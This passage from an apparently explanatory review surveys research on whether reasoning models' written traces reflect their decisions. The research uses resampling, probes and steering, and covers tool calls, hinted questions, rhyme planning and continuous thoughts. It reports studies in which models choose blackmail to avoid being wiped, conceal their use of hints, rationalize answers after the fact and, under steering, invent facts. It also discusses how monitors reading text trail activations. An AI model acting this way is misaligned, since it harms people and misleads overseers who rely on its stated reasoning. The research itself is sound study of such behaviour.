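| Self-preservation | Says that Alex must survive or prevent the wipe |
| Plan generation | Proposes a course of action, such as a threat to expose the affair |
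| Action execution | Writes the email or other final output |

The measure from *Thought Anchors* gave fairly similar scores to all the types. One problem is that an idea often comes back after a researcher removes it. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) attributes the weak results of its single-step edits to this kind of redundancy, since a model can recover the answer from other steps.

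Suppose the trace contains a plan to threaten Johnson, and 95% of continuations end in blackmail. After the researcher removes the plan, the model writes an equivalent one later in 70% of continuations, and 95% of those still end in blackmail. In the other 30%, the model writes no equivalent plan, and 40% of those end in blackmail. The overall rate is 78.5%, so removing the plan seems to lower it by only 16.5 points, but the rate is 55 points lower in the continuations without an equivalent plan.

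Macar and colleagues introduced two measures to deal with this. The first, resilience, is the number of times they had to resample before an idea stopped coming back. After each attempt, they searched the new text for a sentence with a similar meaning and, if they found one, resampled from there. The second, counterfactual++ importance, compares outcomes with the sentence in place to outcomes in runs where nothing similar appears later.

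Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four attempts. Their counterfactual++ importance was also very low, about 0.001 to 0.003. For an even choice between two actions, 0.003 corresponds to a shift of about 4 percentage points. Plan-generation sentences had more effect, and the researchers also report a larger role for sentences that identify leverage. Inserting extra self-preservation statements also barely changed the blackmail rate.

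The high score for plans is less informative than it looks. In most runs where a blackmail plan never reappears, the model took another course, possibly for reasons unrelated to the deleted sentence. Selecting these runs will almost always make an action that requires a plan seem to depend on one. The same selection should, if anything, exaggerate the effect of self-preservation sentences, which makes their low score more convincing. The labelling rule also makes it more convincing, because it counted plans that emphasised survival as self-preservation.

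The result is good evidence that these models did not need to write "My primary goal is survival" to choose blackmail. Macar and colleagues interpret such statements as closer to post-hoc rationalization than to causes of the action. They add that the result doesn't settle whether the models were trying to preserve themselves, because they measured only what the models wrote and did, which may not match what the models represent internally. The result also doesn't show whether the models weighed blackmail against a professional appeal before choosing it.

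### Text the model would not have written

An edit can fail because the new text is not something the model could plausibly have written at that point. Macar and colleagues call such edits off-policy, and plausible ones on-policy. They tested the difference by inserting sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt, ethical concerns or suggestions of another approach. They wrote the off-policy sentences by hand or took them from other models or from other traces by the same model. For the on-policy sentences, they resampled at the chosen point until the model produced one with the intended meaning.

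Off-policy sentences generally had little effect on the rate of blackmail, while on-policy sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The model's reasoning continued as if the sentence weren't there after about 26% of the off-policy sentences and 11% of the on-policy ones. Choosing sentences with the help of the model's own token probabilities did not close the gap.

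The examples suggest that specificity may explain part of the difference. After a passage about Johnson's passcode, the researchers inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this", and the model went on discussing his access. In another trace, the model speculated that Johnson's lover might have the passcode, then wrote its own objection, "However, that's speculative", and turned to the idea of emailing the board. Unlike the inserted sentence, which could follow almost anything, the model's objection identifies a fault in a particular idea.

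On mathematics problems, on-policy edits were not better in every respect. The model ignored 32% of the resampled sentences, compared with 9% of the handwritten ones. A handwritten correction to a calculation may make sense wherever it appears, whereas a doubt about a plan depends more on the surrounding text.

Unnatural edits are hard to interpret, because the model may ignore the text only because it doesn't fit, or change its action only because the text is confusing. Inserting a false success into the Game of 24 trace has this problem, since a competent model would seldom write that 10, 13 and 13 make 24. The shortened four-in-a-row traces are also unlike anything the model would have produced. A safer method is to collect several natural versions of a step and compare what follows each.

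Researchers can also take reasoning that a model wrote for one prompt and insert it into another. Macar and colleagues gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's view that the answer was B. They selected 40 questions on which the hint had worked and, for each, a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the same question without the hint and had it continue from the first part of that trace.

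The researchers gave parts of traces written with a hint to a model that had not seen the hint. The more of a trace they supplied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, so the text must have carried the hint's influence. The rise was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. The researchers call this "nudged reasoning", a genuine but biased process in which the hint influences many small choices. The hint also seemed to discourage reconsideration, since "wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen one. But the same gradual rise might occur if the model that wrote the trace had settled on the answer at the start and then written a persuasive case for it.

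### Reconsidering compared with starting again

When a model reconsiders an answer, its earlier reasoning is still in its context. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) investigated whether this makes a wrong answer harder to abandon. They used 400 rebus puzzles, which represent words through pictures and the arrangement of text. For example, the letters M and A inside a large E give "M-A-in-E", or Maine.

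Across eleven models, between 7.7% and 60.2% of the improved interpretations in the traces were dropped in later reasoning. Each had appeared earlier in the same run, so the model had found a better interpretation and then failed to use it. An improved interpretation was not always a correct solution, because the scoring covered the use of clues as well as the answer.

Guo and colleagues then ran an experiment on Qwen 3.7 Plus and Qwen 3.8 Max. They stopped each trace at the first point where the model had a preferred answer and had identified something that conflicted with it. They either kept the earlier reasoning or replaced it with a standard summary of the evidence and the conflict. The model then either continued once or made three independent attempts. When it made three, a fresh copy of the same model chose among the answers.

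| Model and condition | Wrong answer kept | Wrong answer corrected | Right answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7, reasoning kept, one attempt | 34 of 60 | 6 of 60 | 1 of 22 |
| Qwen 3.7, reasoning removed, one attempt | 15 of 60 | 11 of 60 | 4 of 22 |
| Qwen 3.7, reasoning kept, three attempts | 29 of 60 | 7 of 60 | 1 of 22 |
| Qwen 3.7, reasoning removed, three attempts | 16 of 60 | 10 of 60 | 3 of 22 |
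| Qwen 3.8, reasoning kept, one attempt | 21 of 44 | 5 of 44 | 4 of 31 |
| Qwen 3.8, reasoning removed, one attempt | 4 of 44 | 7 of 44 | 9 of 31 |
| Qwen 3.8, reasoning kept, three attempts | 22 of 44 | 9 of 44 | 5 of 31 |
| Qwen 3.8, reasoning removed, three attempts | 10 of 44 | 9 of 44 | 9 of 31 |

Removing the earlier reasoning made both models much less likely to repeat a wrong answer. It also led to slightly more corrections, but those gains could easily be due to chance. With a single attempt and its reasoning kept, Qwen 3.7 changed 26 wrong answers and got 6 of them right (23%). With the reasoning removed, it changed 45 and got 11 right (24%). For Qwen 3.8, the share of changed answers that were right fell from 22% to 18%. Keeping the earlier reasoning seems to have made the models more likely to stick with their first answer, without making their changes less accurate. It may also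 have helped them keep right answers, which both models lost more often when the reasoning was removed, though the numbers are small.

The three attempts help to separate finding the right answer from choosing it. When Qwen 3.7 lost its earlier reasoning, at least one of its attempts was right on 16 of the 60 puzzles, twice as many as when it kept the reasoning, but it chose the right answer on only 10 of those 16. Qwen 3.8 had a right answer among its attempts on 9 of 44 puzzles whether or not it kept its reasoning, and chose it every time. Generating more alternatives therefore helps only if the model can recognise the good ones.

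The summary used in the reset told the model about the conflict, so the model did not start completely fresh. The reset also shortened the input, which may partly explain the effect. Qwen 3.7 ran with its built-in reasoning off and wrote a trace because the prompt asked for one, while Qwen 3.8 used minimal built-in reasoning that the researchers stored separately. The results may not carry over to the long traces that models write after reinforcement learning.

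## Reading the decision from activations before the reasoning is written

Editing a trace shows how its text affects a decision, but not what the model had computed before writing it. Several groups have looked for this earlier computation in the activations at the end of the prompt, and report that they can often predict a model's choice before it writes the first word of reasoning. This seems to be evidence against the models on the fourth test, whether the action was still undecided when the evaluation began. The strength of that evidence depends on what information in the activations makes the prediction possible.

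### Probes, AUROC and steering

A simple probe takes the activations x from one layer at one token, usually a few thousand numbers, and computes

probability of the outcome = σ(w · x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Training finds weights w that fit examples with known outcomes. Researchers then test the probe on examples it has not seen.

Researchers usually score a probe by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random example with the outcome than to a random example without it. Suppose the probe gives scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three prompts that led to an action, and 0.6 and 0.1 to two that did not. Pairing each prompt in the first group with each in the second makes six pairs. The probe ranks five of them correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives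 1.

A probe may find information that the model never uses. To test for influence, researchers steer the model by changing its activations. One common method takes the difference between two averages:

v = (mean activations when the model acts) − (mean activations when it does not).

They then add αv to the activations h while the model runs. A positive α pushes the model towards the action and a negative α pushes it away, and the larger its magnitude, the stronger the push.

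### Predicting tool calls

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used both methods on two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They studied a decision that agents often make, whether to call an external tool. Their main benchmark, When2Call, gives a model a request and a list of tools, which may be empty. The right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or say that the tools can't help. The researchers reduced these four options to two, calling a tool or not. They built a second benchmark from parts of BFCL, an existing set of tool-use problems.

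They trained separate probes for different layers and positions, from just before the first reasoning token to the end of the trace. Before any reasoning, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. AUROC dipped about 5% of the way into the trace, then recovered to nearly 1 by the end. The probes' early predictions agreed with their predictions at the end of the reasoning in over 80% of cases, and the late predictions almost always matched what the model did.

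Esakkiraja and colleagues ask whether some of the reasoning is therefore "partly performative". But the early and late readings agree in just over 80% of cases, so they differ in almost one in five. In some of those the probe may have been wrong, but in others the model may have changed its decision while reasoning.

### Pushing the decision the other way

To test influence on the decision, the researchers steered each model towards a call on 100 new examples where it had made none, and away from a call on 100 new examples where it had made one. For Qwen, they could also switch off the written reasoning. The table shows how often the decision flipped at the strongest steering setting.

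| Model and benchmark | Pushed towards a call | Pushed away from a call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, When2Call, with reasoning | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen, When2Call, without reasoning | 29% | 18% |
| Qwen, BFCL, with reasoning | 53% | 26% |
| Qwen, BFCL, without reasoning | 27% | 20% |
| GLM, When2Call, with reasoning | 21% | 11% |
| GLM, BFCL, with reasoning | 79% | 58% |

A control experiment used a steering direction of similar size that separates true from false statements in an unrelated logic task. It flipped no decisions, so disturbing the model or running it again does not alone explain the flips in the main experiment.

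In one example, a user asked Qwen to "play baby Shark" when the only tool available set the volume. The probe put the probability of a tool call at 0.16. Without steering, Qwen noted that the tool couldn't play music and told the user so. With steering, it noted the same mismatch, suggested that the volume function might be what the user wanted, and set the volume to 100.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted the steered responses by how they differed from the originals. They agreed on the category for 58 of the When2Call responses in which Qwen had switched to calling a tool. In 53 of these, Qwen invented facts, default values or user wishes to support the call. In the other five, it acknowledged an obstacle and then dismissed it. This looks like post-hoc rationalization, but the test makes such reasoning hard to avoid, because a model that must argue for calling a tool that doesn't fit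 the request has few honest arguments available. When steering pushed Qwen away from a call, both judges usually described the flipped responses as longer and more hesitant, not as inventing support.

The steering results are weaker evidence of an early decision than they seem. The researchers calculated the steering vector from activations before the reasoning, but added it both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote, so it acted on every sentence of the trace and on the final choice. The experiment shows that the vector influences tool calls, but not that the model's state before the reasoning had settled them.

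The comparison with reasoning switched off suggests that the reasoning text affected the decision. Steering flipped up to two or three times as many of Qwen's decisions with reasoning as without. If Qwen had decided at the start and the trace had no effect, the two numbers should have been about the same. With reasoning on, steering acts on more tokens, and the model then reads the slanted text it has written.

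The decisions that flipped also seem to have been less settled, since the models had apparently deliberated longer over them. In all eight combinations of model, benchmark and direction, the unsteered traces were longer on average where steering later changed the decision. For Qwen on When2Call, they averaged 420 tokens where steering towards a call succeeded and 158 where it failed.

### What the prompt gives away

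The main objection to the probe result is that a prompt can make an outcome predictable before the model has decided anything. If a user asks for a song and the only tool listed is a volume control, most readers could guess that a sensible model won't call it. A probe might make the same prediction by detecting the mismatch between request and tool, even if the model hasn't yet used that mismatch to make a decision.

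This objection applies especially to the second benchmark, which Esakkiraja and colleagues made by combining requests that no available tool could meet with straightforward requests that a tool could meet. A probe could predict many of the decisions just by recognising which collection a prompt came from. The researchers do not report a comparison with a predictor that sees only the prompt text, so their AUROC figures don't show how much the activations add.

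*Why2Speak* (2026) studied models deciding whether to intervene, and compared its probes with a classifier that used only weighted word counts from the prompt. The probes did only modestly better than the classifier before the reasoning but much better after it, which suggests that much of the information about the decision emerged during the reasoning. *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026) used a similar baseline to study what activations contain before a model draws a pattern on a grid. At the network's input layer, where activations hold little more than the words themselves, the probe did slightly worse than the text baseline (an R² of 0.132 against 0.149), as expected if the comparison works properly.

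Word counts are a weak baseline because they can't capture whether a tool fits a request. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) used a stronger one, text embeddings from a separate model. The paper adds that beating such a baseline does not show that the text lacks the information. The text must contain it, because the activations at the end of a prompt are computed from the prompt alone, so a powerful enough text predictor could always match the probe. The comparison still helps estimate how much work the model has already done to make the answer easy to read from its activations.

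It also follows that these activations are the same every time the model runs on that prompt, apart from small numerical differences, so they can't predict which way a particular run will go when the runs differ. In the invoice example, half the runs from one point emailed the client, so the best possible probe at that point would give a probability of 50%. A high AUROC over many prompts therefore means that, for most of the prompts, the model makes the same decision in a clear majority of runs. It provides little evidence about close decisions, where weighing alternatives would matter most.

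### Answers the model could give without reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for what they call pre-committed answers in five non-reasoning models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models answered two-choice questions, such as whether a sentence about an iPhone at Iwo Jima contained an anachronism or whether a statement about a footballer was plausible.

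The researchers read the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning. They also replaced the reasoning in 50 correct responses for each model and task, either with three dots or with a slightly altered version that implied the wrong answer. The ranges below cover the five models.

| Task | AUROC before reasoning | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
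|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports plausibility | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probes worked best on tasks where reasoning improved accuracy least. They were almost perfect on anachronisms, where the models seldom needed the reasoning to reach their answer. Yet when the models were given misleading reasoning to read, they changed that answer more than half the time. Cox and colleagues describe such an answer as formed early but held "defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning could still overturn it.

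Cox and colleagues suggest that the probes found general concepts, such as implausibility, that settle the answer to a particular question, rather than a dedicated signal for "my answer is A". This partly answers the objection about prompts. The anachronism question mostly requires recognising that an iPhone doesn't belong at Iwo Jima, so detecting that feature is close to detecting the answer. Recognising that a tool is unsuitable is similarly close to deciding not to use it, but an agent may have other options to weigh.

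### Invented premises and conclusions that do not follow

The researchers then steered the models towards wrong answers along the probe direction, and compared this with steering along random directions of the same size at right angles to it. Strong steering along random directions also changed up to about half of the answers, as guessing between two options would. Steering along the probe direction changed more answers in every case, and the difference was clearest in the larger models.

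Given a statement about Lionel Messi and basketball, one model originally wrote that he is a footballer and judged the statement implausible. Under steering, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and accepted the statement. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, in which a false premise supports the answer. In other cases, which they call non-entailment, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow. For example, one model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that they were the cheapest.

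GPT-5-mini classified the reasoning that led to wrong answers. The paper reports the rates mainly in charts, but also gives counts for a random sample of 200 cases used to check the classifier.

| What was wrong with the reasoning | Cases out of 200 |
|---|---|
| False premise, but the conclusion followed from it | 47 |
| True premises, but the conclusion did not follow | 40 |
| False premise and a conclusion that did not follow | 108 |
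| Neither | 5 |

A false premise appeared in 78% of the traces, and 74% ended in a conclusion that didn't follow from the reasoning before it. When GPT-5-mini classified the same cases again, 37 of the 200 labels changed, though most cases were still labeled as having both faults. The sample was limited to cases that ended in a wrong answer, and it included strongly steered models, some of which wrote near-nonsense. The results therefore show how reasoning breaks down under steering but don't measure how often models rationalize in normal use.

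The researchers argue that non-entailment shows that the answer can change independently of the written reasoning. But they also note that they steered at every token after the prompt, including those that gave the answer, so the steering may have changed the answer directly at the end. Stopping the steering just before the final answer would distinguish the two possibilities.

Their results were different for GPT-OSS 20B, the one reasoning model they tested. The probe's AUROC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect even there. They suggest that reasoning models make more of the decision in the trace, perhaps because reinforcement learning rewards them for using it. Alternatively, the steering method may not suit the model. Esakkiraja and colleagues left GPT-OSS 20B out of their own steering tests because its design, in which each token uses only part of the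 network, would require a different technique.

### Reasoning towards a hint

Hints in a prompt can be used to check, without altering a model's activations, whether it defends its answer with reasons that played no part in the choice, as people sometimes do. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) summarises experiments in which biased prompts reduced accuracy by as much as 36%, while the models wrote detailed justifications for the wrong answers. According to *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned the hints they had used only 25–39% of the time.

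In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) tested whether probes could detect motivated reasoning before the reasoning began. They gave three models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, a tag naming the "correct" choice, or an answer the researchers had written as if the model had given it. If a model answers C without the hint but switches to B when the hint points to B, the researchers call its reasoning motivated. If it stays with C, it has resisted the hint. If it answers B both with and without the hint, it is aligned with the hint.

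A keyword filter excluded traces that mentioned the hint, though it may have missed some. Before any reasoning was written, probes distinguished motivated cases from all others with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82, which is well above chance but far below the near-perfect figures for tool calls and anachronisms. When separating only motivated from aligned cases, these early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small language model, after it had read the whole trace. Probes at the end of the trace did better than GPT-5-nano.

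Predicting these labels is more informative than predicting the answer alone, because the labels compare what the model did with what it would have done without the hint. But an early probe could succeed without detecting a commitment. A model that is unsure of a question is presumably easier to sway, so signs of uncertainty would help predict that it will follow a hint. A probe could also separate motivated from aligned cases by checking whether the hint matches the answer the model was already inclined to give. Mirtaheri and Belkin did no steering, and they leave open which features their probes use and whether those features cause the behaviour.

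They also trained probes to identify which option the hint had named. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 0.99 at the start of the reasoning, close to the chance level of 0.25 in the middle, and 0.95 at the end. The researchers suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. The probe could identify the hinted option at the end even when the model had resisted the hint, so the probe's success does not show that the model followed it.

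### When the text lags behind the activations

The studies so far mostly compare the beginning of a trace with its end. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, followed the answer throughout. They used DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and two sets of questions with four options each. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to solve. At each point in a trace, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways:

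- A probe read the activations up to that point.
- The researchers cut the trace there and made the model answer at once.
- Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and reported which answer it indicated, if any.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from early in the trace, while the text monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started much lower and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference by fitting a curve to each method's accuracy over the trace and averaging the gap between the slopes:

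gap = average of |slope for the probe − slope for the monitor|.

| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answers compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A value near zero means that the two curves rise at the same rate, though one may still be higher. For R1 on GPQA-Diamond, the probe still predicted somewhat better than the monitor, but both improved about equally with further text. The contrast between the two sets of questions is much smaller for GPT-OSS.

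The researchers call reasoning performative when a model keeps writing as if it were still working out an answer it is already confident in. In one case, about the phrase "New World Order", the probe assigned over 90% confidence to R1's eventual answer from the start. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

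That trace names alternatives and evaluates them, but the evaluations seem to have made no difference. Still, the monitor had instructions to report what the text indicated, not to work out the answer itself. Many readers could predict a strong model's answer to an easy question by answering it themselves, so some of the gap on MMLU-Redux must reflect how easy the questions are. The tool-calling prompts have the same problem. The forced answers show that R1 could already give the answer when the researchers interrupted it, but not that it would have kept that answer if a later check had failed.

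In a second example, the probe made a confident early prediction that later changed. R1 was answering a question about Python 3, and the probe's confidence in the answer that would be right for Python 2 had risen to 90%. At step 38, the trace turned to the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) supports the link with difficulty by inserting errors into a model's reasoning. The model still reached the right answer on tasks it found easy, but on hard tasks it followed the incorrect reasoning. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation that the study's statistical model explained, and the type of error for 0.8%. Probes could detect how far the model would rely on the written reasoning, but steering along the directions they found did not reliably change that reliance. One probe's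 accuracy also fell from 99.9% to 75% after the researchers corrected the labels.

### Whether written reversals reflect real doubt

Boppana and colleagues also tested whether backtracking and "aha" moments are performative. In 215 of the 522 MMLU-Redux traces they compared, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Reversals of all kinds, most of them reconsiderations, occurred 20 times per 1,000 steps in these traces and 45 times per 1,000 steps in the other 307.

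According to the paper's abstract, such reversals appear "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. These figures support a weaker claim, because reversals were only about twice as common in the less confident traces, and the consistently confident ones still contained a fair number. The less confident group also included every trace that started or dipped even slightly below 90%, so a trace in that group didn't necessarily have a large shift.

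If written reversals expressed changes of belief, they should also occur close to those changes. The researchers looked for changes of at least 20% in the probe's confidence in its leading answer, within ten steps of a reversal in the text. For R1, reconsiderations were twice as common after such a change on MMLU-Redux, but not on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, reversals seemed to come before changes in the probe's confidence. The patterns also shifted substantially with a different window or threshold. There is therefore some evidence that models write more reversals when they are less certain, but no consistent evidence about whether a reversal records a change of mind or helps to cause it.

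Scalena and colleagues used forced answers to find where the answer in a trace stops changing, and also trained probes to find that point from a single run. They report that the probes work across model families. The probes locate where an answer settles more directly than a prediction made from the prompt does. But that point is still defined by forced answers, which measure how the model would answer if stopped, not how it would respond to a good objection.

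### The final answer or the next word

A probe may also detect a candidate the model is about to mention rather than the one it will choose. Suppose a model considers in its reasoning whether Ben has a key, rejects the idea and concludes that Clara has it. Just before the model writes either name, its activations must contain whatever it needs to produce that name. A probe that correctly reads "Clara" just before the name appears in the conclusion could therefore be detecting the next word, whether or not the model had decided on Clara earlier.

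Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, distinguished the next candidate a model names from its final answer by training a separate probe to predict each from the same activations. In their artificial task, several candidates had symmetrical roles, so surface features did not reveal the answer. They read the activations just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, and only when it had not yet mentioned the right one.

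For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe identified the candidate about to be named with an accuracy of .966, against .234 by chance. It identified the final answer with an accuracy of only .221, against .186 by chance. The chance levels differ because the next candidate was always a wrong one, which leaves fewer possibilities. Subtracting chance from each figure gives an emission gap of

(.966 − .234) − (.221 − .186) ≈ .70.

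Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern, at .867 and .240. In Qwen, the probe for the final answer was still at chance sixteen tokens before the answer appeared in the conclusion, and reached .857 one token before. The probe had some sensitivity, since it could recover an artificial signal that the researchers had added at one-tenth strength, but it might have missed information that the model stores in another form.

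Han and colleagues then report a counterexample of their own. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with its reasoning mode on, and used a probe that drew on all the earlier activations in the trace. At one layer, the probe beat the baseline accuracy by .628 when predicting the final answer, but by only .230 when predicting the next option named. It beat the baseline by .402 even before the trace had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions that Qwen got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one only 11.5%, so it was tracking the answer the model would give and not just the correct answer.

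The two experiments used different models, tasks, positions and probes, and an attempt to vary these separately failed because some of the probes did not train properly. One plausible explanation for the different results is how much work the model has to do in the trace. On the artificial task, the same probe method found no sign of the final answer at the end of the prompt, and Llama was at chance when it had to answer without reasoning. On multiple-choice questions, a model can often recall the answer immediately. This explanation would fit the difference between easy and hard questions in *Reasoning Theater*, but the experiments do not test it.

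The problem affects the tool-calling study more at the end of the reasoning than before it starts. Before the reasoning, the next words are about the user's request, so the probe is probably not just reading the next word. At the end, the model is about to write either a tool call or an ordinary reply, so an almost perfect reading is no surprise. The dip at 5% is hard to interpret because Esakkiraja and colleagues read a single token at each position. Boppana and colleagues found that probes of this kind were close to chance throughout R1's traces, while probes that combined many tokens worked. The decision may have become less certain at the dip, or the information may have been in other tokens.

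### What a successful probe establishes

If a probe can predict the final choice from the model's activations, the activations contain information about the likely choice. If the probe clearly beats a good predictor that sees only the text, the model has probably already done some of the computation that determines its choice. If steering along the probe's direction changes the choice more than steering along other directions, the model responds to that information or to something closely related.

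None of these results shows that the model would make the same choice whatever it wrote next. To show that it has already committed to a choice, researchers would need to test whether contrary evaluations can still change the outcome on prompts where a probe gives a confident early reading. They should take those evaluations from the model's own traces, since models are often unaffected by text they would not have written. They could also steer the model only at the end of the prompt, and not during the reasoning. If the choice matched the steering despite contrary evaluations, researchers would have good reason to say that the model had decided before it reasoned.

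A failed probe doesn't show that the model was undecided before it wrote its reasoning. On logical deduction, Cox and colleagues' probes were fairly weak, yet removing the reasoning seldom changed the models' answers. A model might also hold several candidates in its activations without writing any of them down, and a probe trained to find one answer could miss them.

For tool calls, the evidence suggests that a model's activations already favor one choice before the reasoning is written, and strongly so for most of the prompts tested. The easiest decisions may need no search, and a trace that lists alternatives for them could well have no effect on the choice. Whether the same is true of close decisions is unknown, because the benchmarks contain many clear cases and the probe results are not broken down to show the prompts on which a model's choice varies from run to run.

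## Exploration in hidden states without written words

A model may have considered several options even if its trace mentions only one. A network's activations at one token and layer, called a hidden state, can represent several candidates at once. Suppose a model represents candidate A by the vector (1, 0, 0), B by (0, 1, 0) and C by (0, 0, 1). The state (0.8, 0.6, 0) then represents both A and B, with more weight on A and none on C. Researchers call such a mixture a superposition. Later layers could select A or B, and the text would show only the selected candidate.

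Holding two candidates is not yet a search. Any model that gives two next words a fair probability has two candidates in its activations.

### Rhymes chosen before the line is written

The best-known evidence of hidden candidates comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a second network to imitate much of the model's computation using 30 million "features", units that often respond to a recognisable concept such as a word or a rhyme. They traced which features contributed to an output, then checked the result by changing those features in the original model.

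Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, before the second line began, although the researchers had expected the model to improvise the line and find a rhyme at the end. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like" earlier in the line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that led up to "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting the features for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

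This is good evidence that the model planned, since it had a target word early and wrote towards it, but weaker evidence that it explored alternatives. The suppression experiment shows that "habit" was available as a second choice, but not that the model had compared it with "rabbit". "Rabbit" rhymes and also fits with the carrot, so it may have had more support from the start, and the model may not have worked out a line for each word. The researchers also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, either because their method missed some or because the model does not always plan.

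Later studies suggest that planning depends on the model's size. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 open-weight models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the rhyme in models with 8 billion to 14 billion parameters. But the words leading up to the new rhyme did little to make it more likely. The steered models produced it about as often after the original words as after the words they had written under steering. These models seem to have had a target rhyme but, unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku, not to have written towards it.

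In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) found no such plan in four open models with 0.6 billion to 2.6 billion parameters. Steering Gemma 2 2B at the line break made the injected word the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but did not change the rhyme. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which starts with the injected word and keeps the original rhyme.

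Jacopin had chosen features by the words they promote, which could miss a plan stored in another form. So he also replaced Gemma's whole hidden state at the line break, in every layer, with the one from a poem that differed only in the last word of the preceding line. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses this kind of swap to tell where a model uses information about a rhyme from where that information is merely present. In Jacopin's test, the new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the swap, a difference that chance could explain. Gemma may have chosen the rhyme only at the end of the line, by looking back at the word it had to rhyme with. Jacopin interprets his results as a limit on where planning occurs, not as a refutation of the Claude study.

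### Thoughts that never become words

A model can also reason over several steps without writing any of them down. Ordinary generation keeps only the sampled token and discards the other candidates. Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, skips the sampling and feeds the hidden state straight back in:

next input = last hidden state of the network.

Each such vector is a continuous thought. Developers train the model in stages, replacing more of the written steps with continuous thoughts each time.

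Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that this allows a network to search several branches at once. Their problem was a version of directed graph connectivity in which the model has to say which of two points it can reach from the start. They constructed a two-layer transformer whose continuous thought after c steps is

thought(c) = (1 / √|V(c)|) × Σ u(v), summed over all points v in V(c),

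where V(c) is the set of points within c links of the start, |V(c)| is their number and u(v) is the vector for point v. The vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

In one example, a graph has the links R → A, R → B, A → C, B → D and E → F, and the task is to decide whether R leads to D or to F.

| Step | Points in the continuous thought | Weight of each point |
|---|---|---|
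| 0 | R | 1 |
| 1 | R, A, B | 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 |
| 2 | R, A, B, C, D | 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 |

The first layer gathers both ends of each link in one place. The second layer finds the links that start at a point already in the thought and adds the points they lead to. A final operation removes noise and makes the weights equal. After two steps, the thought's inner product is 0.45 with the vector for D and 0 with the vector for F, so the network outputs D. A written depth-first search might follow A to C first and then have to backtrack.

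The number of continuous thoughts needed grows with the length of the longest of the shortest routes in the graph. The best known construction with written steps, from Merrill and Sabharwal, needs a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of points, although nobody has shown that fewer would fail. However, each continuous thought records which points the model has reached but not how it reached them. The construction does a breadth-first search without ranking branches by how promising they are, and makes a single comparison at the end.

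Zhu and colleagues then trained a two-layer model from scratch on ProsQA, a set of such puzzles phrased as statements like "Every dax is a wug". It solved nearly all of them, while the same network with a written chain of thought solved about 75%, and guessing would give 50%. Its continuous thoughts were more similar to the vectors for reachable points than to those for other points. They were most similar to the vectors for points on the correct route, so the trained model favoured some branches over others. It also gave extra weight to newly reached points off the correct route, even though training had shown it only that route.

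### When models can do without their hidden thoughts

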